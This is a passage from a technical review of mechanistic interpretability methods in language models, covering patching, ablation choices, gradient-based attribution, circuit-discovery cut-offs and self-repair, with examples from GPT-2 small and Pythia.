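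Only a few heads had a large effect when the receiver was the final residual stream at the last position. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from 0) sharply lowered the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these three heads name movers. They attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers took the residual stream at each name, applied the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only there, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

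Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These heads attend to names as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction. When the researchers reversed the sign of the heads' output, the copying test succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when the model is wrong. A rule that keeps only components whose removal lowers the logit difference would discard both heads, even though they strongly affect the output.

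Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". They used path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver and found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They call these four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause.

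These four heads can reverse the answer, although none of them was among the five with a large direct effect. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that separately altered which name was repeated and where it first appeared. They used ordinary activation patching, so every later component could change in response.

| Name information | Original position | Reversed position |
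|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are average logit differences. Reversing the position information alone gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary", whereas swapping the names alone keeps "Mary" higher but halves the difference. The formula $2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$ fits the six values with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position information and −1 for the reversed, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated and swapped names.

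Tracing back one step further, to the S-inhibition heads' values, led to two groups of heads at the second "John". One group attends to the earlier "John", and the other attends to the token just after it, using information that earlier heads have placed there. Patching both groups with altered position information produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop.

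The full circuit has 26 heads, including some backup heads that copy the name only when the name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, and left the MLPs intact. The circuit's average logit difference differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model rules out whichever name has appeared twice, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses made the model rank "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases. An extra sentence about "John" did so in only 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. This is decent evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition, though they concede that someone could have found such simple examples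 without knowing the circuit.

### Testing the claim that the other paths don't matter

The 87% figure compares two averages, so a circuit that is too confident on some sentences and not confident enough on others could score well because its errors cancel. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) points this out and proposes a stricter test. A researcher lists the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds a different input to all the other paths at once, and measures how far the output moves on each example.

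Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that both add to a residual stream:

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

Each appearance of $x$ is the start of one path to the output. To test whether the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ is unimportant, take a reference input $x_r$ and a random other input $x_c$, and change only the $x$ where that path starts:

$$y_H = x_r + f_0(x_r) + f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_c)\big).$$

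The layer $f_0$ now runs twice, once on each input, so its direct contribution stays the same while its contribution to $f_1$ changes. If the path is unimportant, $y_H$ will be close to $y$.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the absolute change over many input pairs, so errors of opposite sign don't cancel. They compare this average, $U$, with the change $U_0$ that results from treating all the paths under study as unimportant. The share explained is $1 - U/U_0$.

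They applied the test to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer model without MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head finds the earlier "N", looks at the token that followed it and predicts "athan". In the usual minimal account, a head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses this record to find the token that followed the earlier "N".

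The model had two induction heads, and the dataset was 100,000 passages of web text. Treating all paths through both heads as unimportant changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. Keeping only the paths in the minimal account explained 28.2% of that change, leaving a difference of about 0.50, so the standard account does not explain most of what these heads do.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the remaining errors to find what was missing. The first-layer heads also pass on information about the current token, and adding those paths raised the share explained to 48.6%. Letting the heads match up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also seemed to favour earlier tokens of kinds that tend to recur, such as surnames, even when the preceding tokens didn't match. Adding the paths for this raised the share to 73.5%, leaving a difference of about 0.19.

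In the first round of tests, small omissions also added up. Discarding only the extra paths into the induction heads' values left 64.1% explained, compared with 48.7% for their queries and 53.3% for their keys. Discarding all three sets together left only 28.2%.

A set of paths that cancel one another on the test data will also pass the test as unimportant, although they may not cancel on other text. $U$ is an average, so it can hide rare failures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum change when rare failures are the concern.

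### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

When a behaviour has no natural contrasting prompt, researchers use an ablation that works on any dataset. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over the dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input drawn at random.

Different replacements can give very different scores. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the reasons into two effects, which they call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the model loses information about the input that the component was carrying. In spoofing, the replacement inserts misleading information. For instance, a name mover's output from another random sentence may promote the wrong name, which does more damage than promoting no name. A replacement can also conflict with what the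 other components carry and give later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

Only deletion reflects what the component contributes, so Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M(x, a)$ the prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the gap between two predictions, optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big).$$

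Gradient descent, starting from the component's average activation, finds $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage on average. Zero, mean and resample ablation also use values that don't depend on the current input, so on average they do at least as much damage as $a^*$, and any extra damage is spoofing.

Li and Janson measured every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task and found that most of the total damage was that extra damage. For the median component, the loss increase under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Removing a component might therefore raise the loss by 0.09 under zero ablation but only 0.01 under optimal ablation, so a cut-off between those values would keep the component under the first method and discard it under the second.

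The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson used patching from a sentence with different names as the standard, because it disturbs the rest of the computation least among the older methods. The rank correlation with this standard was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Changing the cut-off can't correct a difference in ranking, so zero ablation is the weakest choice for finding which components this task depends on.

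Wang and colleagues also found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that maintaining performance requires keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

The choice of ablation method also affects how the hand-built Mary-and-John circuit compares with circuits found by search. Under the older methods, Li and Janson's search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods had penalised the hand-built circuit for spoofing by the components left out.

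Because optimal ablation searches for the most helpful constant, it may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson consider this unlikely in complex tasks, arguing that spare mechanisms waste capacity. GPT-2 small's backup heads are a reason to doubt this, since they are a spare mechanism for this task.

In a small informal test that a hobbyist posted online in 2026, two ways of ablating the same attention head had opposite effects. The test used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. One feature in layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B responded to the second occurrence of a recently repeated word. Zeroing the output of head 3 in that layer reduced the feature's activation by 57% on 2,000 artificial sequences. Replacing the head's output with its average over the same sequences increased the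 activation by 7%.

Zero ablation removes both the head's average output and its variation from input to input, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. In this case the feature seems to depend on the average. The head may supply a steady offset that helps keep the feature active, or its sudden absence may simply disrupt the layer, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The test covered one model and one layer, and didn't include resample ablation. The two methods agreed in another case, where ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30%.

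Zero ablation tests whether a head can be skipped altogether, because it removes the head's average output along with the rest. If optimal or mean ablation shows no damage, one can still skip the head's computation, provided that one adds the stored constant in its place.

### When a patch moves the answer but not the computation

A patch from another prompt can change the output without showing what the component does. Suppose the source prompt asks for the largest of several numbers and the answer is 8, while the target prompt asks for the smallest. If patching a head makes the model favour 8, the head could have carried either the instruction to pick the largest number or the number 8 itself.

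*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses a same-answer control to separate these. The control takes its activation from a prompt that has the same answer but requires a different computation, such as picking the middle number from another list whose middle number is also 8. If the control raises the score for 8 as much as the original patch does, the original patch hasn't specifically transferred the computation.

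In one test, Quirke examined directions in a head of Qwen2.5-7B that carried information about comparisons like largest and smallest. Adding this information to a later layer raised the log probability of the source prompt's answer by 0.222, but same-answer controls could raise it by a comparable amount. On ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, the addition never changed its choice.

A related control keeps the computation the same and changes the context. In clock-time problems, moving a head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the source's answer by 1.209. The increase was 1.338 when the source prompt asked for the same computation as the target, so the activation carried something broader than "add". Ablating this head damaged performance on the task, and restoring its original activation at the prompt's tokens repaired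 82% of the damage. Quirke found no clean transfer of a computation in the cases tested, but the full set of controls covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and many results lack confidence intervals. The failures therefore don't prove that no head carries a transferable instruction.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, built the distinction into their prompts. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, a strip of panels that each held a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a given shape. The source and target runs had different images and different questions. They chose the letters so that the model would output a different one depending on whether the patch carried the question, the layout, the location of the correct panel or the finished answer.

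They then copied the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20, the target's answer stayed the same in at least 99.6% of cases. From layers 23 to 29, the model named the letter in the target's own image at the location from the source run, so the patch had carried a location. From layer 30 onwards, it gave the source's letter in at least 95% of cases. Recording only whether the answer changed would have shown strong effects from layer 23 to the end, but would not have revealed the switch from carrying a location to carrying a finished answer.

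### Effects relative to a contrast

Patching measures the effect of a difference between two runs. A component that produces the same output in both runs therefore gets a score of exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. In the toy network, head A writes the same vector on the original and the contrasting input, so patching it changes nothing, although zeroing it removes 1.2 of the 3.0 logits.

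Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100, which the model usually completes with another number. The probability of a numerical completion was 88.1%. It fell to 82.5% when they added noise to the number's representation in the input to head 5.6, and to 83.9% when they did the same for head 6.1. When they gave the heads a different number instead, the probabilities were 88.0% and 88.3%. They suggest that these heads help to recognise that the token is a number at all, which stays true when one number replaces another. The noise may have caused some of the drop by pushing the heads into unfamiliar states, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

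This selectivity helps identify which heads distinguish one number from another, because it filters out everything the prompts have in common. But it also means that a low score doesn't show a head can be safely deleted. Wang and colleagues chose contrasting sentences that still called for a name, and they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages that kept this information. Their test therefore doesn't show that the 26 heads alone could make GPT-2 small expect a name. Setting every other head to zero could break the task, even though the circuit kept 87% of the performance in their test.

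## Gradient estimates and the cut-offs applied to attribution scores

Activation patching needs at least one extra run of the model for every component it tests. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching them one at a time is infeasible. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. It takes two ordinary runs of the model (forward passes) and one backward pass, which computes how fast the output would change with each activation. Researchers then apply their cut-off to the estimated effects instead of to activation sizes.

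### A first-order estimate

Let $L(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of one component's activation $a$, with everything after the component free to respond. Patching changes $a$ to $a'$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean run gives

$$L(a) - L(a') \approx (a - a') \cdot \nabla L(a).$$

The right-hand side is the change in activation times the gradient. It estimates how much the logit difference would fall if the gradient kept its clean-run value throughout that change. The two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and the backward pass gives every gradient.

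In the toy network from the first section, the output depends only on the stream's first coordinate after both heads have written to it. Calling that coordinate $x$, we have

$$L = 2x + \max(0,\, 10x - 3).$$

The slope is 12 while the neuron is on and 2 while it is off. In the clean run, $x$ is 0.5 and the neuron is on. Removing head A lowers $x$ by 0.1, so its estimated effect is 1.2. This equals its total effect because the neuron stays on. Removing head B lowers $x$ by 0.4, so its estimated effect is 4.8, but its total effect is 2.8. The estimate is too high because it uses a slope of 12 for the whole change, while the neuron switches off halfway through, when $x$ reaches 0.3.

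Even with this error, the estimates correctly rank B above A, unlike the norms of the heads' outputs. The gradient is zero along the second coordinate, and it includes the neuron's amplification of B, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

The way the network stores its weights also doesn't affect a cut-off on the estimate. In the first section's rewritten version of the network, the neuron's activation shrinks from 2 to 0.2, but its gradient grows from 1 to 10, so the estimate stays at 2.

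The estimate inherits the limits of the intervention it imitates, though: a component with the same activation in both runs still scores zero.

### Saturation and cancellation

Taking the gradient with B removed gives the opposite error. There, $x$ is 0.1, the neuron is off and the slope is 2, so the estimated effect of restoring B is 0.8. A cut-off of 1 would discard the head whose removal does the most damage. This error is due to saturation, where the activation sits in a flat region of a non-linear function and the gradient does not reflect the effect of a larger change.

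Attention is especially prone to saturation. If only one key varies, the attention weight is an S-shaped function of how well that key matches the query. Suppose a patch moves the match score from 6 to −6. The attention weight falls by 0.995, from almost one to almost zero, but the linear estimate is a fall of only 0.03 because the curve is nearly flat at 6. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys that the estimate ranked low despite their large true effects. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

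The other cause of missed components is cancellation. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small relative error in either one can produce a large relative error in their sum. Suppose the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

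Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem with a procedure they call GradDrop. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes a separate estimate for each blocked layer, and averages the absolute values. With $L$ layers, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell\big|,$$

where $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. If the whole indirect effect in the example runs through one layer of a 24-layer model, blocking that layer gives 5.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.05. The average is about 0.27, roughly five times the plain estimate. This score can rescue a component from a cut-off, but it no longer estimates the total effect.

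Three neurons stood out among those that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly on single pairs of prompts, by counting the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and the corrections helped further. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

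The estimates are used only as a screen, and components are then patched one by one in descending order of estimated effect. Patching exposes inflated estimates, but components whose estimates are too low are never patched. The evaluation measured only how well the estimates ranked components, not how closely they matched the true effects. The results therefore support testing the top-ranked components first, but not a fixed cut-off such as ignoring everything below 0.01.

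To bound the effects the screen may have missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. They then find the smallest $\theta$ for which a statistical test can reject, for every component outside the top 1,024, the hypothesis that its effect is at least $\theta$. This gives a reason to ignore low-scoring components, but it bounds each component's effect separately. It also relies on the components' effects roughly adding up when they are patched together. With many prompts, it bounds the average effect across them, but the researchers saw a few components that mattered for only one prompt, such as one containing a particular name.

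### Scoring edges and averaging gradients

Circuits consist of components and the connections between them, called edges. Each edge runs from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head and each MLP counts as one component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. For head B in the toy network, EAP estimates 0.8 for the edge to the final stream and 4.0 for the edge to the neuron. The true effects are 0.8 and 2.0.

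Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over the whole change. As B's output shrinks from its clean value to zero, the neuron is on for half of the change, so the average slope is (12 + 2)/2 = 7. Multiplying this slope by 0.4 gives 2.8, which equals the total effect.

EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna and others introduced in 2024, applies this idea to edges, but it moves the whole input instead of one component's output. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write its score as

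$$S = \big(a(z_1) - a(z_0)\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L\big(z_0 + t(z_1 - z_0)\big)}{\partial a}\, dt,$$

where $z_0$ is the contrasting input, $z_1$ is the clean input and $a$ is one coordinate of what the edge carries. An edge's score is the sum over its coordinates. In practice, one averages the gradient at a handful of points.

Moving everything at once changes what the score means. Suppose both toy heads grow from zero to their clean outputs together, so $x$ rises from 0 to 0.5. The neuron is on for the last 40% of the way, and the average slope is 6. Head A then scores 0.6 and head B scores 2.4. In this example the scores are shares of the output, and they add up to the whole logit difference of 3.0. The total effects are larger, since removing A alone lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and removing B alone lowers it by 2.8. A cut-off of 1 on the scores would therefore discard A even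 though its total effect is greater than 1.

Wu and colleagues point out that EAP-IG also introduces error by weighting the gradients along the path equally, even where the activation barely moves. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1. Its contribution to the output is ten times its value, capped at 1, so the true change in the output is 1. But the gradient is 10 for the first 55% of the path and 0 after that, so EAP-IG gives a score of 5.5.

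Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that point, which gives the correct score of 1 in this example. They prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output. They also prove that EAP-IG can fail to do so. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact, as the toy heads do through the neuron.

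### From scores to a circuit

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and others introduced in 2023, measures effects by patching instead of estimating them. It starts with every edge in place and goes through them in turn. For each edge, it replaces what the edge carries with the value from the contrasting run and measures how far the output distribution moves from the full model's. If $C$ is the set of edges still in place, ACDC removes edge $e$ for good when

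$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus e}) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_C) < \tau.$$

KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and $\tau$ is the cut-off.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied ACDC to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its copying task, the model read five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and then had to produce the target. The published formula does not subtract the previous step's divergence. However, the final circuits had divergences of 0.24 to 0.50, at least 150 times the cut-offs, which is possible only if the test used the increase at each step.

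The effects of small removals can add up. In the 410-million-parameter model, ACDC removed about 77,000 of 80,581 edges with a cut-off of 0.00025. The final divergence was 0.29, more than a thousand times the most that any one removal could add. If each removal had only just passed the test, the total would have been about 19.

Makou and colleagues had no known correct circuit to calibrate against, so they tried 11 cut-offs per model and chose one that balanced circuit size against divergence. The chosen values differed by a factor of six between models. Moving to the next cut-off up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of two or three.

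With gradient scores, researchers more often keep the $k$ highest-scoring edges, so the cut-off is a rank and the score of the last edge kept varies from task to task. The edges kept this way may not connect. Makou and colleagues report that, in the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. To reach 50%, EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges. These results come from a single task, and EAP-IG had the best average results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a standard set of models and tasks. MIB builds its circuits backwards from the output, which keeps them connected.

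### Signed or absolute scores

Ranking edges also means deciding how to treat negative scores, which belong to edges that work against the right answer. Ranking by signed score puts these edges last, while ranking by absolute score places them near the top if their effect is large. The better choice depends on whether the circuit should perform the task well or behave like the model.

Both goals have a measure based on the faithfulness curve. For a circuit with $k$ edges, define

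$$F(k) = \frac{L(\text{circuit}_k) - L(\text{contrast})}{L(\text{clean}) - L(\text{contrast})},$$

where every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the contrasting run. $F$ is 0 if the circuit does no better than the contrasting run and 1 if it matches the full model. MIB's performance measure is the area under this curve, so higher is better. Its distance measure is the area between the curve and the constant value 1, so lower is better.

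The performance measure can give higher scores to circuits that depart from the model. A curve that stayed at 1 would have an area of 1, but Gemma-2-2B circuits for the Mary-and-John task reach areas above 5 because they leave out negative edges, which normally suppress the right answer. Since leaving out these edges changes the result this much, they are not inert.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried to improve how edges are chosen after EAP-IG scores them. They computed the scores on ten resampled versions of the training data. Among edges with a non-negligible average score, 9.1% changed sign across samples in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, and 6.5% did in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions.

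Nikankin and colleagues used confidence intervals to test the effect of discarding edges whose scores can't be distinguished from zero. On the validation data, this filter improved the performance measure in all six combinations of model and task. On the Mary-and-John task, however, the distance from the full model rose from 0.041 to 0.097 in GPT-2 small and from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen, although it fell in Gemma. A score that can't be distinguished from zero therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the edge. Some of these edges may matter on particular prompts but have effects that cancel out in the average.

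Nikankin and colleagues also tried reserving part of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replacing the step-by-step selection with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. On the test data, combining the two brought circuits closer to the model in four of six cases, mostly by small amounts. For GPT-2 small, the distance fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The optimiser found circuits with much higher total scores, yet faithfulness hardly improved. They take this as evidence of a gap between the scores and the edges' true importance, which better selection can't make up for.

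### The chosen target determines the circuit's size

Researchers often report a circuit's size as the smallest number of edges that reaches some level of faithfulness. This level is another cut-off, and the conclusion can depend on it. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 small, both trained further on the same billion tokens. For one version, the training added small disturbances to the token embeddings, chosen to raise the model's loss, which made that version more robust. Both versions still got over 99% of Mary-and-John prompts right.

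Elimadi ranked edges by absolute EAP-IG score and measured faithfulness on 200 prompts:

| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model has a smaller circuit than the robust model (512 edges against 1,000). At 85%, both need 1,000 edges. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 and the robust model still needs 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. The standard model's curve is nearly flat in the middle, so raising the target from 87% to 91% multiplies its circuit size by eight.

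The edge count also depends on how the curve is read. The robust model passes 95% at 2,000 edges but drops back to 92% at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, and its advantage at that target would shrink from eightfold to twofold. The measured sizes are also far apart, so a count of 16,000 means only that the curve crosses the target somewhere above 8,000.

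At high targets, the direction of the result seems reliable for this model and task. All four robust versions that passed Elimadi's checks needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90% and 95%, and so did a version trained on different text. But reporting only the 70% figure would have led to a different conclusion about which model is simpler than reporting only the 95% figure.

Very small circuits did worse than no circuit. With 32 edges, the standard model's faithfulness was −1.08, so adding the highest-scoring edges made the wrong name more likely than it was in the contrasting run. Elimadi suggests this happened because ranking by absolute score included edges with negative effects. An edge that scores high in the full model may not be useful when most of the other edges are missing.

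### How stable the selected edges are

A cut-off that separates necessary edges from inert ones should select roughly the same edges on fresh prompts of the same kind. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set, found a circuit for each and measured how much the circuits overlapped. They did this for three tasks and four models, including GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those of EAP-IG, and usually more, with similar faithfulness, so part of the variation between circuits comes from the scoring method.

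Changing the wording had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. The prompts' several templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. An edge that scores below the cut-off on one phrasing can therefore be among the most important on another.

Scores for individual prompts can also mislead. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but after Wu and colleagues added more edges, it was about 80 away from 1. This happened because the denominator of $F$ was close to zero, as it was for similar prompts. If the full model's logit difference changes by 0.05 between the two inputs and the circuit's changes by 1.05, the faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only one logit. Wu and colleagues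 recommend being more lenient towards prompts on which the model's response is weak.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different circuits for different templates. The lack of shared edges isn't enough to show this, because circuits with different edges can do the same job. Makou and colleagues tested that possibility by running ACDC separately on copying prompts made of words from four frequency ranges and on a mixed control set. With three samples of each across the five models, this gave 75 circuits.

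In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges selected for a given frequency range appeared in all three circuits. Yet in every model, a circuit's accuracy on another sample's prompts was within about 2% of its accuracy on its own. Circuits also worked well on other frequency ranges, though in the largest model those from common words reached only 72% accuracy on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues varied vocabulary but not sentence structure, so Wu and colleagues may still be right about templates. Still, the result means that an edge's absence from one circuit is weak evidence that it has no effect, and its presence is weak evidence that the model needs it.

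Evaluation can hide such gaps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compared it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges. For the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions, accuracy across the models was 0.12–0.62 at the edge level and 0.51–0.99 at the source level. The difference was 0.85 in the largest model. The result of testing an edge cut-off at the source level therefore depends largely on edges that the cut-off discarded.

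A single score per edge can't be enough, because the same edges can be useless, decisive or redundant depending on which others are in place. The edges that ACDC selected in only one condition gave an accuracy of zero on their own. In the largest model, adding them to the edges common to all conditions raised accuracy by 0.76 on average for the condition they came from and by 0.73 for the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.01. But a circuit made of the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions, which leaves out the edges selected in only one, performed about as well as the full circuits.

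## Removing several components together: redundancy and self-repair

Most of the tests described so far change one component at a time. They can miss an important component, because another may do the same job once the first is removed.

### Two components that can replace each other

Suppose heads A and B both write the right name, and a later layer caps their combined effect at 3 logits. If each head can supply 3 on its own, the logit difference is

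$$L = \min(3,\; a + b), \qquad a = b = 3.$$

Removing either A or B alone leaves 3, but removing both leaves 0. This is an OR relation, in which either head is enough. The cap also causes saturation, so the gradient is zero for both heads. Any cut-off on single-removal effects or gradient estimates would therefore discard both heads.

The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both, minus the two separate effects:

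$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B.$$

The interaction here is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. In the first section's toy network it was 3.0 − 1.2 − 2.8 = −1.0, because both heads fed the same neuron. The sum of the separate effects understates the joint effect when the interaction is positive and overstates it when the interaction is negative.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, so researchers need a way to choose which components to remove together.

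### Backup heads, copy suppression and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found redundancy while studying the Mary-and-John task. When they ablated the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the model still mostly preferred the right name. Other heads contributed more after the ablation, and Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated this experiment with zero ablation and added up the direct logit attributions of each group of heads:

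| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The rows for heads don't add up to the last row because they leave out the MLPs and the embedding. The name movers had supplied 2.52 logits, yet the model lost only 0.28. The backups offset 1.11 of the loss and the remaining heads offset 1.17, so the heads labeled "backup" account for only about half of the recovery.

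Some of the rest probably comes from the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. In 2023, Callum McDougall and others found that one of them, head 10.7, suppresses the token the model is predicting, which they called copy suppression. Removing the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses it less, which offsets part of the loss.

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in 2023 when they ablated whole layers of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers partly erase what earlier layers write, and erase less of it when an earlier layer is ablated.

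These studies all compared a component's direct effect with what happened once it was gone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, wrote the comparison as a formula:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

The first term is the change in the correct token's logit, and the second is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For the logit differences in the table, the formula gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of the 2.52 that the name movers contributed.

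Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair on ordinary text instead of narrow tasks. They applied resample ablation to each head of Pythia-1B separately, on a million tokens. Ablating many of the heads in the later layers led to self-repair, though the repair was usually incomplete. They also found self-repair in other models, including Llama-7B.

Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes later components compensated for almost none of the removed head's effect, and sometimes they overcompensated, so that the correct token's logit rose. For head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect showed no clear correlation with the change in the logit when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

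They were less worried about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so their effects usually still stand out when partly compensated. The risk is greatest near the cut-off, where uneven repair can push one component below the cut-off and leave a similar one above it. The risk is also serious when repair is complete, as it can be on a narrow task.

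### Two sources of repair

Part of the compensation occurs even if no later head or MLP responds. Removing a head usually reduces the residual stream's norm, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. A frozen divisor leaves out this effect. If the divisor falls by 2%, a gap of 10 logits between two tokens grows by about 0.2.

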